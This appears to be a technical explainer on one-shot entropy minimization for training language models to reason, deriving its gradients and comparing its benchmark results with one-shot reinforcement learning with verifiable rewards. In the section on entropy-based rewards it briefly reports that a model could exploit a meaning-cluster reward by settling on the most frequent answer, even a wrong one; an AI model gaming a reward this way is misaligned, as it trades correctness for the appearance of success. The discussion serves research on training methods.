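# One-shot entropy minimization: training a language model to reason on one unlabeled problem

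## Background: token entropy, reward training and the tests used

One-shot entropy minimization (one-shot EM) trains a large language model further on a single problem, without the answer. The model writes attempts at the problem, which nobody checks for correctness, and each training step changes its weights to raise the probability of words it already gave a high probability. In May 2025, Zitian Gao and colleagues at the investment firm Ubiquant reported that about ten such steps raise a model's scores on reasoning tests as much as reinforcement learning on thousands of problems with checked answers.

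The result is surprising because one-shot EM trains without the answer key that reinforcement learning uses to reward the model. If scores still rise, the gain must come from something the model could already do or from how the tests measure performance.

### Logits, temperature and entropy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits x into probabilities that add up to 1:

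p(v) = exp(x(v)) / Σ exp(x(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 12 and 11.

The software divides all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the same two tokens get 0.88 and 0.12, and at T = 2 they get 0.62 and 0.38. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Picking the top token at every position is called greedy decoding, which papers also write as temperature 0. It produces essentially the same answer each time, while sampling at a positive temperature produces a different one on each try. Work on EM involves both a training temperature, at which the model samples the answers it then trains on, and an evaluation temperature, at which it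 answers the test questions.

Changing the temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. A training method that only multiplied all the logits by the same positive factor would therefore leave greedy answers unchanged. For a greedy score to go up, training has to change which token ranks first at some positions.

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

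With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.056 for a 99/1 choice between two tokens, and 0.69 for a 50/50 choice. A uniform spread over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give about 11.9. Substituting the softmax formula for p(v) gives the entropy in terms of the logits, H = log Σ exp(x(v)) − Σ p(v) x(v). *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to compute the entropy at each position, then averages over the tokens of a response.

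Entropy doesn't depend on which token is correct, so a model that puts 99% on the wrong digit has the same entropy as one that puts 99% on the right digit. Token entropy also differs from uncertainty about the final result, since a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of a step that all lead to the same number.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. When given a maths problem, it may solve the problem or continue the text as if the problem were one item in a list. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers the request and then stops.

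This affects the scores because the grading software looks for a final answer in an expected form and marks a response without one as wrong. Wang and colleagues print an example from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that Alibaba trained on mathematical text. Given a cubic equation, the model copied out the problem and then repeated the word "Highlight", with no final answer. The base model scores 36.0% on MATH500, a standard maths test, while the instruction-tuned version scores 73.4%. Some of that gap is surely due to mathematical ability, since the tuned version had extra maths training, but some of it is due to how the models present their answers.

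A model's score before training also depends on the evaluation set-up. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), another paper on entropy minimization, reports initial scores of zero or near zero for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter version, and attributes them to trouble following instructions. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, which uses the Qwen team's own evaluation code and prompt template, the 7-billion-parameter model starts at 51.0% on MATH500. A large rise from a low initial score can therefore come partly from the model learning to finish an answer properly.

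### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Gao and colleagues compared one-shot EM to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model samples answers to a problem, a program compares each final answer with a known correct one, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The program does not check the reasoning that led to the answer.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model samples a group of answers, eight in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Each answer i gets a reward r(i) of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then computes an "advantage", which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

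A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and this part of the training signal disappears.

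The GRPO loss in Wang and colleagues' experiments has two further terms. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, keeps the model close to its starting version. An entropy term with a negative coefficient (−0.001 by default) lowers the loss when token entropy rises, which keeps the model trying different lines of reasoning. One-shot EM reverses the sign, so training lowers token entropy. Papers in this area use "entropy loss" for both raising and lowering entropy, so the sign is worth checking in each paper.

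RLVR normally uses thousands of training problems. One-shot RLVR uses a single problem and its answer, copied to fill a training batch. One-shot EM also uses a single problem but doesn't need the answer.

### The tests and how papers score them

Gao and colleagues used six tests, four of them in mathematics:

- MATH500: 500 problems from the MATH collection of high-school competition problems, in subjects from prealgebra to precalculus.
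- Minerva Math: 272 undergraduate science and engineering problems from MIT's open course materials.
- OlympiadBench: olympiad-level problems, of which Wang and colleagues use the 675 that are in English, text-only and mathematical.
- AMC23: 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 12A and 12B), for pupils in grade 12 and below.
- KK: "knights and knaves" logic puzzles, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out who is who.
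- MBPP: short Python programming tasks, which a program grades by running the code against test cases.

Wang and colleagues leave out the last two and add the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), with 30 problems each. AIME problems are very hard for models of this size, so the two papers' average scores are not directly comparable.

Scores on the small tests are noisy because each problem counts for so much: 2.5 percentage points on AMC23, against 0.2 on MATH500. A common remedy is avg@8, the mean accuracy over eight passes through the test, with answers sampled at a positive temperature. If the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 40 AMC23 problems, the standard deviation of its score would be about 8 points for a single pass and about 3 for the mean of eight. Wang and colleagues use avg@8, at temperature 0.6, only for the AMC and AIME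 tests, and greedy decoding for the rest. Gao and colleagues use avg@8 for all six tests.

Averaging of this kind removes only the randomness of sampling answers at test time. It does not make 40 problems more representative of mathematics or show whether a second training run would give similar results. Scores can also change without any training. Wang and colleagues compared the downloaded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a copy of the same untrained model that their training software had saved at a different numerical precision. The score went from 28.1% to 34.7% on AMC23 and from 36.0% to 39.6% on MATH500. They attribute the difference to the precision setting and add that the saved copy's score has some randomness of its own. A difference of a few points between two methods on AMC23 is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

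### Where the idea comes from

Entropy minimization is about two decades older than its use on language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) studied classifiers trained on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Standard likelihood training learns nothing from the unlabelled examples, so they maximized L − λH, where L is the log-likelihood of the labelled examples, H is the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled ones, and λ is a weight. The entropy penalty favours boundaries in regions with little data, which is sensible if the classes form well-separated groups. In simulations, the average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had all the labels. When they built a case in which the groups in the data were unrelated to the labels, cross-validation set λ close to zero, and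 the method did about as well as ordinary supervised training. The labels thus provided a check on the entropy term that one-shot EM lacks.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) uses no labels. It adapts a trained image classifier to unfamiliar data, such as blurred or noisy photographs, by lowering the entropy of its predictions during testing. Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that more confident predictions are, on the whole, more often correct. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, Tent reached an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimates the network's normalization statistics. The researchers also warn that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to whichever class is already ahead. Tent avoids this by optimizing over a batch of images, and it updates less than 1%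 of the parameters to preserve what the network has learned. One-shot EM trains on a single prompt, but a written solution contains many token predictions that share the same weights, so it is not as close to the trivial case as it may seem.

Tent can make a model worse. It raised the error rate of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers. Presumably, a model that is wrong this often makes too few confident, correct predictions for Tent to reinforce. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), work on EATA, a successor to Tent, found that adapting on high-entropy samples can hurt performance. EATA avoids this by updating the model only on samples whose entropy is below a set threshold, as described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023).

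In April 2025, Wang and colleagues published their paper on one-shot RLVR, which also reported that training with the entropy term alone, without any reward, improves scores. That term had its usual sign, so it pushed entropy up. Gao and colleagues cite the finding as a forerunner of their own, although their method pushes entropy down.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (21 May 2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues presented three ways of lowering entropy: fine-tuning on the model's own unlabelled outputs (EM-FT), reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward (EM-RL), and adjusting the logits as the model answers, without changing its weights (EM-INF). They claimed gains in mathematics, physics and coding. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, published the same month, also uses the model's confidence as a reward.

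Gao and colleagues followed later in May. They reduced the procedure to one prompt and about ten steps, and repeated it many times, reporting 13,440 trained models. Most of their headline results came from Qwen models, which may have seen the test problems, or similar ones, during pretraining. A revised version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, is on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026. For this version the team pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data they had strictly filtered to remove overlap with the tests. According to the abstract, the method still takes about ten gradient steps on one unlabelled example, and improves performance in mathematics, logic and coding.

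## The training procedure, step by step

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, define the loss as the mean token entropy of a generated answer:

L = (1/N) Σ H(t), with the sum running over the N positions t that count.

H(t) is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position t, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. A position counts if it comes after the prompt and doesn't hold padding, the filler that makes answers the same length so the software can process them together. Leaving out the prompt keeps training from making the model more confident about the wording of the question.

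The loss is a mean over tokens, so an answer with a lot of predictable text can have a low loss even if a few steps are still uncertain. A 100-token answer with ten 50/50 choices and no other uncertainty has a loss of 0.069. With the same ten choices in a 500-token answer, the loss is 0.014.

### One step and its settings

A training step runs as follows:

1. The model, with its current weights, samples answers to the prompt at a training temperature of 0.5. Each answer can have up to 2,048 tokens.
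2. The software computes the model's full next-token distribution at every position of these answers.
3. It calculates the entropy of each distribution and averages the results.
4. Backpropagation works out how the average would change with each weight, and the optimizer moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

Gao and colleagues run ten such steps with a batch size of 64 and a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, settings they chose by comparing repeated runs. The prompt is the wind-pressure problem, an algebra exercise about wind on a sail. It fits their rule of picking a problem that the model solves only some of the time.

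The 2025 paper doesn't specify whether a batch of 64 means 64 separately sampled answers to the one prompt. If it does, which is the most natural reading, the whole run uses 640 answers and at most 1.3 million generated tokens. The paper also doesn't specify whether the entropy is computed from the raw logits or from logits already divided by the training temperature. The loss formula contains no temperature, which suggests the raw logits, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose, because the choice changes the size of the updates.

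### What the update does to each token

The effect of the loss on a single position follows from the entropy formula in terms of logits, H = log Σ exp(x(v)) − Σ p(v) x(v). Take the derivative with respect to the logit of one token, k. The log term contributes p(k). The term Σ p(v) x(v) changes in two ways: x(k) itself changes, which contributes p(k), and all the probabilities change, which contributes p(k) (x(k) − Σ p(v) x(v)). The two p(k) cancel, leaving

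∂H/∂x(k) = −p(k) (x(k) − Σ p(v) x(v)).

By the softmax formula, x(k) equals log p(k) + log Σ exp(x(v)). The entropy formula, rearranged, gives Σ p(v) x(v) = log Σ exp(x(v)) − H. Subtracting one from the other turns the bracket into log p(k) + H, so

∂H/∂x(k) = −p(k) (log p(k) + H).

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a token's logit rises only if log p(k) + H is positive, that is, if p(k) is greater than e^(−H). The quantity e^H, known as perplexity, is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. For example, if a distribution has a perplexity of 4, the same as an even choice among four tokens, a token needs a probability above 25% for its logit to rise.

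Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is about 0.898 and the threshold e^(−H) is about 0.407, so only token A's logit rises. Subtracting the whole gradient from the logits, a step of size 1, has this effect:

| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | −0.232 | 0.677 |
| B | 0.300 | +0.092 | 0.245 |
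| C | 0.100 | +0.140 | 0.078 |

Entropy falls to about 0.81. If B was the right token, the step has lowered its probability from 30% to about 24%.

In the same example, if the software divides the logits by a temperature of 0.5 before computing the entropy, the gradient for A becomes −0.546, more than twice as large. Two teams with the same learning rate could therefore train at quite different speeds if they handle temperature differently.

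A token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.389, so the logits of the top two tokens both rise. But the top token's logit rises much more, so after a unit step the second token's probability has fallen from 0.400 to 0.382.

The strength of the push also varies from position to position. With two tokens, it is p(1 − p) times the difference between their logits, which is zero at 50/50, 0.10 at 60/40, 0.22 at 80/20 and 0.05 at 99/1. EM therefore acts most strongly where one token is clearly more likely than the other but not nearly certain. In a real vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, nearly all tokens have probabilities so close to zero that they get almost no push, because of the factor p(k).

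At each position, the most probable token gets the largest upward push, since both p(k) and log p(k) + H are highest for that token. If training acted on each position's logits separately, it could never change which token ranks first, and greedy answers would stay the same. But the optimizer changes weights, which are shared by every position in every text. An update that makes the model more certain about a line of algebra in the sail problem also shifts logits elsewhere, where it can change which token ranks first. Any gain on greedy test answers must come from these side effects. The gradient formula describes only the push at each position in the training answers, so we can't infer from it that the side effects will be improvements.

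### What the direct loss leaves out

Lowering the entropy of the answers already on the page is a narrower aim than lowering the entropy of the answers the model will write. The second quantity is an expected value, and it depends on the weights in two ways, because the weights determine both the entropy along a given answer and the probability of writing that answer. For answers y sampled at temperature 1, the gradient of the expected loss is

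∇E[L(y)] = E[∇L(y)] + E[L(y) ∇ log p(y)].

Ordinary backpropagation through the EM loss treats the sampled answers as fixed text, because sampling a token is a discrete choice that backpropagation doesn't pass through. It therefore estimates only E[∇L(y)]. The full gradient also includes the score-function term, E[L(y) ∇ log p(y)]. Descending along this term shifts probability from high-entropy answers to low-entropy ones.

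The two parts of the gradient can have opposite signs. Suppose a model writes two-token answers, starting with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its next choice is split 70/30 after A and 99/1 after B. The direct loss has a gradient of about −0.049 for A's logit, so a descent step on that loss alone raises the logit, because A is already the more likely first token. The score-function term for the same logit is about +0.067, because the second token is more uncertain after A than after B. The full gradient is therefore about +0.018, and a descent step using it would lower A's logit.

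Gao and colleagues remark that the gradients of their loss resemble the score-function estimator used in reinforcement learning. This is true within a single position, where the update is the same as in a small reinforcement-learning problem in which the model picks one token v and gets an advantage of log p(v) + H. In the three-token example, the advantages are about +0.39 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.40 for C. The resemblance does not hold across positions, because the direct loss gives a token no credit for making later tokens more certain.

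The direct loss, which Agarwal and colleagues call EM-FT, is closer to fine-tuning a model on its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the sampled tokens. If the answers come from the model at temperature 1, this has no effect on average, because each token appears as often as the model predicts. At temperature 0.5, the model would pick the three tokens in the example about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on those picks would push the logits by +0.18, −0.10 and −0.08 on average, compared with +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14 for EM. The entropy loss sharpens the distribution at any training temperature.

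*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) presents a fine-tuning method of this kind, SePT, which trains on fresh answers from the latest version of the model while the sampling temperature rises from 0.6 to 1. The paper compares SePT with EM-FT, but runs EM-FT with very different settings from those of Gao and colleagues: many prompts, a training temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200 times lower than theirs. A result for "entropy minimization" under those settings is weak evidence about the effect of ten large steps on one prompt.

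### Negative entropy as a reward

Other work lowers entropy through reinforcement learning, where the reward for each sampled answer is the negative of its mean token entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* calls this method RENT and uses the reward in GRPO in place of the check against a known answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues' EM-RL takes a similar approach with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

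If four answers in a group have mean entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the GRPO formula from the background section gives them advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then raises the probability of every token in the answer with the lowest entropy, including tokens that ranked second or third in probability when the model sampled them. With the direct loss, the gradient at a position depends only on the distribution there, not on which token the model sampled, so training on an answer can lower the probability of a token in it. The sampled token matters only because it becomes part of the context for later positions.

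In short, the reward form selects among whole answers, and the direct loss sharpens the distribution at each step of all of them. The typical settings differ as well:

| Method | Role of entropy | Prompts | Learning rate | Training temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot EM (Gao and colleagues) | Loss | One | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| EM-FT as run in *A Model Can Help Itself* | Loss | Many | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
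| RENT (*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*) | Reward | Many | 10⁻⁶ | Varies |

RENT mostly trains on the test problems, without their answers. One-shot EM trains on a problem that isn't in the tests, so its gains have to carry over to new problems.

Selecting whole answers by their entropy can teach a model to repeat itself, because repetitive text is very predictable and so earns a high reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tested this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that already produced a fair number of repetitive answers. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, regardless of the prompt. The paper proposes a different confidence measure, self-certainty, and argues that entropy is the weaker signal even for models strong enough to avoid an early collapse.

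The RENT experiments went better. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, rose from 54.8% to 59.7% on MATH500. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT averaged 57.7% over five tests, against 55.5% for Intuitor, the method that uses self-certainty. Each team's comparison thus favours its own reward, but the set-ups also differ in other ways. Instruction tuning may partly explain the contrasting results, since a model that reliably finishes its answers produces fewer loops that the reward could reinforce.

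The collapse of the small Qwen model is only indirect evidence about one-shot EM. The direct loss has no term that uses the predictability of the rest of a loop to make the looping answer more likely. It can still make loops worse, because once the model starts repeating a phrase, sharpening the distribution makes the next repetition more certain. Ten training steps also give loops less time to worsen than a full reinforcement-learning run does.

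### The premise and where it fails

Gao and colleagues base the method on the assumptions that sampling from a language model is random and that correct answers generally have lower entropy than incorrect ones. The second assumption fits the reward form best, because that form compares answers and reinforces those with the lowest entropy. The direct loss doesn't compare answers. Positions where the model is nearly certain contribute almost nothing to the loss's gradient, so if correct answers do have lower entropy, incorrect ones may well supply more of the update.

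The direct loss needs a related condition to hold for individual choices. When the model spreads its probability over several tokens, the most likely token has to be a good choice often enough. In a simple example, each test problem comes down to one choice between two tokens, and answers are sampled at temperature 1. The model gives the correct token a 60% probability on three quarters of the problems and 40% on the rest, so its expected score is 55%. If training pushed every distribution to certainty without changing which token leads, the score would rise to 75%. If the correct token led on only a quarter of the problems, the same training would lower the score from 45% to 25%. The score under greedy decoding would not change in either case.

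The condition fails where a model is consistently wrong. If it usually misremembers a formula, its most likely tokens produce the incorrect version, and lowering entropy makes them even more likely. *Tent* probably failed on the photographs of house numbers for this reason. Token entropy also reflects uncertainty about wording. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports that confidence correlates with accuracy mainly in the last few tokens of an answer, but one-shot EM weights all tokens equally.

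Measuring entropy over meanings solves the problem of wording, but the model can still be confidently wrong. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes EMPO, a method that samples a group of answers, clusters them by meaning and rewards each answer according to how probable its cluster is, so a common result earns a high reward however the model phrases it. According to the paper, a model could exploit this by settling on the most frequent answer, even a wrong one, without careful reasoning. EMPO limits this risk by leaving out cases where the entropy is very high, because the model's predictions are unreliable there, and cases where it is low, to keep the outputs varied. One-shot EM has no such filter during training. It relies on the choice of prompt and on stopping after about ten steps, before over-confidence starts to lower the scores.

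## Benchmark results against reinforcement learning with many examples and with one

Gao and colleagues got their largest gains with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ten steps on the wind-pressure problem raised its scores on all six tests (all figures are percentages):

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | KK | MBPP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 44.1 | 1.0 | 48.9 | 29.2 |
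| After multi-prompt EM | 68.0 | 18.8 | 33.2 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| After one-shot EM | 78.8 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 70.3 | 17.4 | 65.1 | 51.1 |
| Gain from one-shot EM | 25.8 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

The August 2025 version of the paper gives the average gain as 24.9 points, but the average score rises from 29.2 to 51.1, a gain of 21.9. The average gain on the four maths tests alone is 24.7, which an earlier version of the paper, limited to those tests, reports correctly. The 24.9 is probably a mistake made when the team added the logic and coding tests.

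After training, the model solves about 129 more of the 500 MATH500 problems, and its score on Minerva Math more than triples. Its score of 1.0% on the knights-and-knaves puzzles before training is suspiciously low, since a random guess at a three-character puzzle is right one time in eight. The untrained model may often have failed to give an answer the grader could read.

Multi-prompt EM, which lowers entropy on many prompts, did worse than one-shot EM on every test except MBPP, even though more training data usually helps. Gao and colleagues point out that the one-shot loss falls steadily from the third step, while the multi-prompt loss keeps fluctuating, and they conclude that a single prompt makes the optimization more stable. But the multi-prompt loss would fluctuate somewhat whatever the model learns, because each batch contains different prompts and some prompts produce higher entropy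 than others. A steady loss on the single training prompt also doesn't explain why scores on other problems go up.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general instruction-tuned model of the same size, averages 50.3% on the six tests in the same evaluation, without any EM. Ten steps of EM therefore brought the maths base model to about the overall level of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The EM-trained model scored higher on AMC23 (70.3% against 51.9%) and lower on MBPP (65.1% against 80.7%). The similar averages are consistent with the possibility that part of the gain comes from learning to complete an answer properly.

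### Models trained on thousands of problems

Gao and colleagues compared the result with four models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on 12,000 to 230,000 problems. The last column below excludes AMC23.

| Model | Training problems | Steps | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Mean of four | Mean without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-Zero-7B | 230,000 | 240 | 83.8 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 62.7 | 55.9 | 53.6 |
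| OpenReasoner-Zero-7B | 129,000 | 600+ | 79.2 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 24,000 | 4,000 | 76.8 | 30.9 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 12,000 | 300 | 80.0 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one-shot EM | 1 | 10 | 78.8 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 70.3 | 56.0 | 51.3 |

One-shot EM has the highest mean score across the four maths tests, about 0.2 points above Prime-Zero-7B. That lead is less than the 0.6 points that one AMC23 problem adds to the mean. Prime-Zero-7B scores higher on the other three tests, by 5.0 points on MATH500, 1.2 on OlympiadBench and 0.7 on Minerva Math. Without AMC23, one-shot EM ranks third.

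AMC23 has this much influence because a simple mean gives its 40 problems the same weight as the 500 in MATH500. How much avg@8 reduces the noise depends on how much the model's chance of success varies between problems. If we treat the 40 problems as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 7 points when the model either always or never solves each problem, because all eight passes then give the same result. If the model instead has a 70% chance on every problem, the standard error is about 2.6 points. The real figure must lie between these two.

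A comparison between two models can be more precise than this suggests, because both attempt the same 40 problems and tend to miss the same ones. Calculating the gain in precision would require results for each problem, but the table only has totals. The 7.6-point lead over Prime-Zero-7B on AMC23 is about three problems.

Outside mathematics, SimpleRL-Zoo matches the one-shot EM model on KK, with 17.4%, and beats it by nearly 11 points on MBPP, with 75.9%. Its mean over all six tests is 49.3%, compared with 51.1% for one-shot EM.

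In their original abstract, Gao and colleagues claim larger improvements than reinforcement learning achieves with thousands of examples. In the results section, they say only that EM greatly narrows the gap to the best reinforcement-learning models, and the scores fit this weaker claim better. In the abstract of the later ICML version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, they claim substantial gains but no longer say that these exceed the gains from reinforcement learning.

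The table lists how many problems each team used and how many steps they trained for, but not which model they started from or how well it scored before training. A high final score could therefore come from reinforcement learning or from a strong starting model. Comparing the methods themselves requires reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, preferably with the same training problem, which one-shot RLVR provides.

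### One-shot RLVR

Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested how far they could shrink the training set for RLVR without losing its benefits. They took 1,209 problems with known answers from DeepScaleR, a collection drawn largely from mathematics competitions, and trained some models on all of them and others on a single problem.

In a one-shot run, each batch holds 128 copies of the problem. The model writes eight answers to each copy, so every step produces 1,024 answers of up to 3,072 tokens, at a training temperature of 0.6. Each step includes eight weight updates, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training lasts up to 2,000 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and up to 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The team saves and tests a copy of the model every 20 steps.

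With the smaller model, the best single problem was a geometry exercise about a circle through three given points. Training on it raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six maths tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave almost the same result, 73.6% on MATH500 and 35.9% on average. Training on the wind-pressure problem alone gave an average of 35.0%, and training on the two problems together gave 36.6%, about the same as the 36.7% from training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set.

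The benefit extended beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, training on the geometry problem raised the small model's score from 48.0% to 55.8%, and training on the wind-pressure problem raised it to 52.0%. RLVR on all 1,209 problems lowered the score to 42.2%, so training on one problem evidently doesn't have to generalize less well than training on more than a thousand.

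To find out which part of the GRPO loss produced the gain, Wang and colleagues removed its terms one at a time while training on the wind-pressure problem. The small model reached 71.8% on MATH500 with the reward term alone and 74.8% with the complete loss. With only the KL penalty and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), its best score was 39.0%, no better than the 39.6% they measured for an untrained copy of the model saved by the same software. The reward for matching the answer key is therefore enough to produce most of the gain from one-shot RLVR, which the KL penalty and weight decay can't produce on their own.

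The 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with a slightly larger gap between one problem and many. Its average across the six tests rose from 22.4% to 40.2% with the wind-pressure problem, to 42.5% with four problems and to 42.8% with all 1,209. The single problem gave about 87% of the gain from the full set.

### Test scores after the training problem is solved

In one-shot RLVR with either the wind-pressure or the geometry problem, the model's accuracy on the training problem gets close to 100% before step 100. Test scores keep rising afterward, which Wang and colleagues call post-saturation generalization. The small model's average test score rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 in the wind-pressure run, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in the geometry run.

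This is puzzling because a group of eight correct answers gives GRPO no reward signal. But a model with close to 100% accuracy still fails sometimes. If it gets the answer right 99% of the time and each of the 128 copies of the problem forms its own group, about 8% of groups, or about ten per step, will contain at least one wrong answer. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6, so training strongly discourages the rare wrong answer.

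The entropy term also helps one-shot RLVR. Without it, the small model's test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and raising the training temperature to 1.0 added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since the reward can only separate better solutions from worse ones if the model keeps producing varied solutions. The later gains in one-shot RLVR therefore depend partly on keeping entropy up, whereas one-shot EM lowers it throughout training.

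In the wind-pressure run, the model overfit the training problem after about 1,400 steps. By step 1,860, its answers to that problem mixed several languages, with the correct calculation somewhere inside. The same model still scored 74% on MATH500, and its answers to the test problems remained readable. When the model was trained on all 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving noticeably after about step 1,000, although accuracy on the training problems was still below its ceiling at step 2,000.

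Gao and colleagues compare their results to post-saturation generalization in one-shot RLVR, where test scores improve for more than a thousand steps after accuracy on the training problem has levelled off. They make the comparison because the EM loss also levels off early, but their training curve doesn't support it. The average test score peaks at around step 10, when the loss is already low, and then declines as the loss falls further. A plausible reason is that once the model has mastered its problem, the RLVR signal mostly disappears and returns only when an answer is wrong, whereas the entropy loss still pushes the model towards greater certainty wherever uncertainty remains, even if its answers are already correct.

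### Labels, steps and sampled answers

The two methods differ far more in the amount of training than in the number of labels:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One-shot EM | One-shot RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers in the loss | 0 | 1 |
| Training steps | 10 | Up to 1,000 |
| Sampled answers per step | 64, if the batch consists of separate answers | 1,024 |
| Sampled answers in total | About 640 | Up to about 1 million |
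| Maximum length of an answer | 2,048 tokens | 3,072 tokens |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Test scores during training | Peak at around step 10, then fall | Can rise long after the model solves the training problem |

EM saves a great deal of labelling compared with RLVR on thousands of problems, but only one easily calculated answer compared with one-shot RLVR. Its practical advantage over one-shot RLVR is computing time. A full one-shot RLVR run samples about 1,600 times as many answers as EM, because it takes 1,000 steps instead of 10 and samples many more answers at each step.

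RLVR achieves most of its benefit early in a full run. In the wind-pressure run with the small model, about 14 of the 17.4 points gained on the six-test average came in the first 100 steps. Those steps used about 102,000 answers, 160 times as many as one-shot EM. Another of Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs, with a number-theory problem, reached its best MATH500 score of 64.0% after only 20 steps, or about 20,000 answers. EM still needs far fewer answers, by a factor of tens or hundreds if the aim is a large early gain rather than the highest possible score. Part of EM's speed also comes from a learning rate 20 times higher, and neither paper tests one-shot RLVR with such large updates.

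Training a model with one-shot EM takes less compute than testing it. Eight passes through MATH500 alone require 4,000 answers, over six times as many as the training run. The short training runs presumably made it feasible for the team to train 13,440 models. Results vary widely between seeds, so a user may have to train several models and pick the best. Sixteen runs would sample about 10,000 answers, only 1% as many as a full one-shot RLVR run, but picking the best model reliably would require a set of problems with known answers.

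### The row labelled one-shot RLVR

The comparison table in Gao and colleagues' paper has three rows for RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with training sets of 1,209 problems, 16 problems and one problem. The scores for 1,209 and 16 problems are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' paper on all four maths tests. The scores in the one-problem row are also there, but they belong to a run with four problems. The wind-pressure problem alone gave different scores on all four tests:

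| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Mean of four | Mean without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot EM, wind-pressure problem | 78.8 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 70.3 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| One-shot RLVR, wind-pressure problem | 79.2 | 27.9 | 39.1 | 60.3 | 51.6 | 48.7 |
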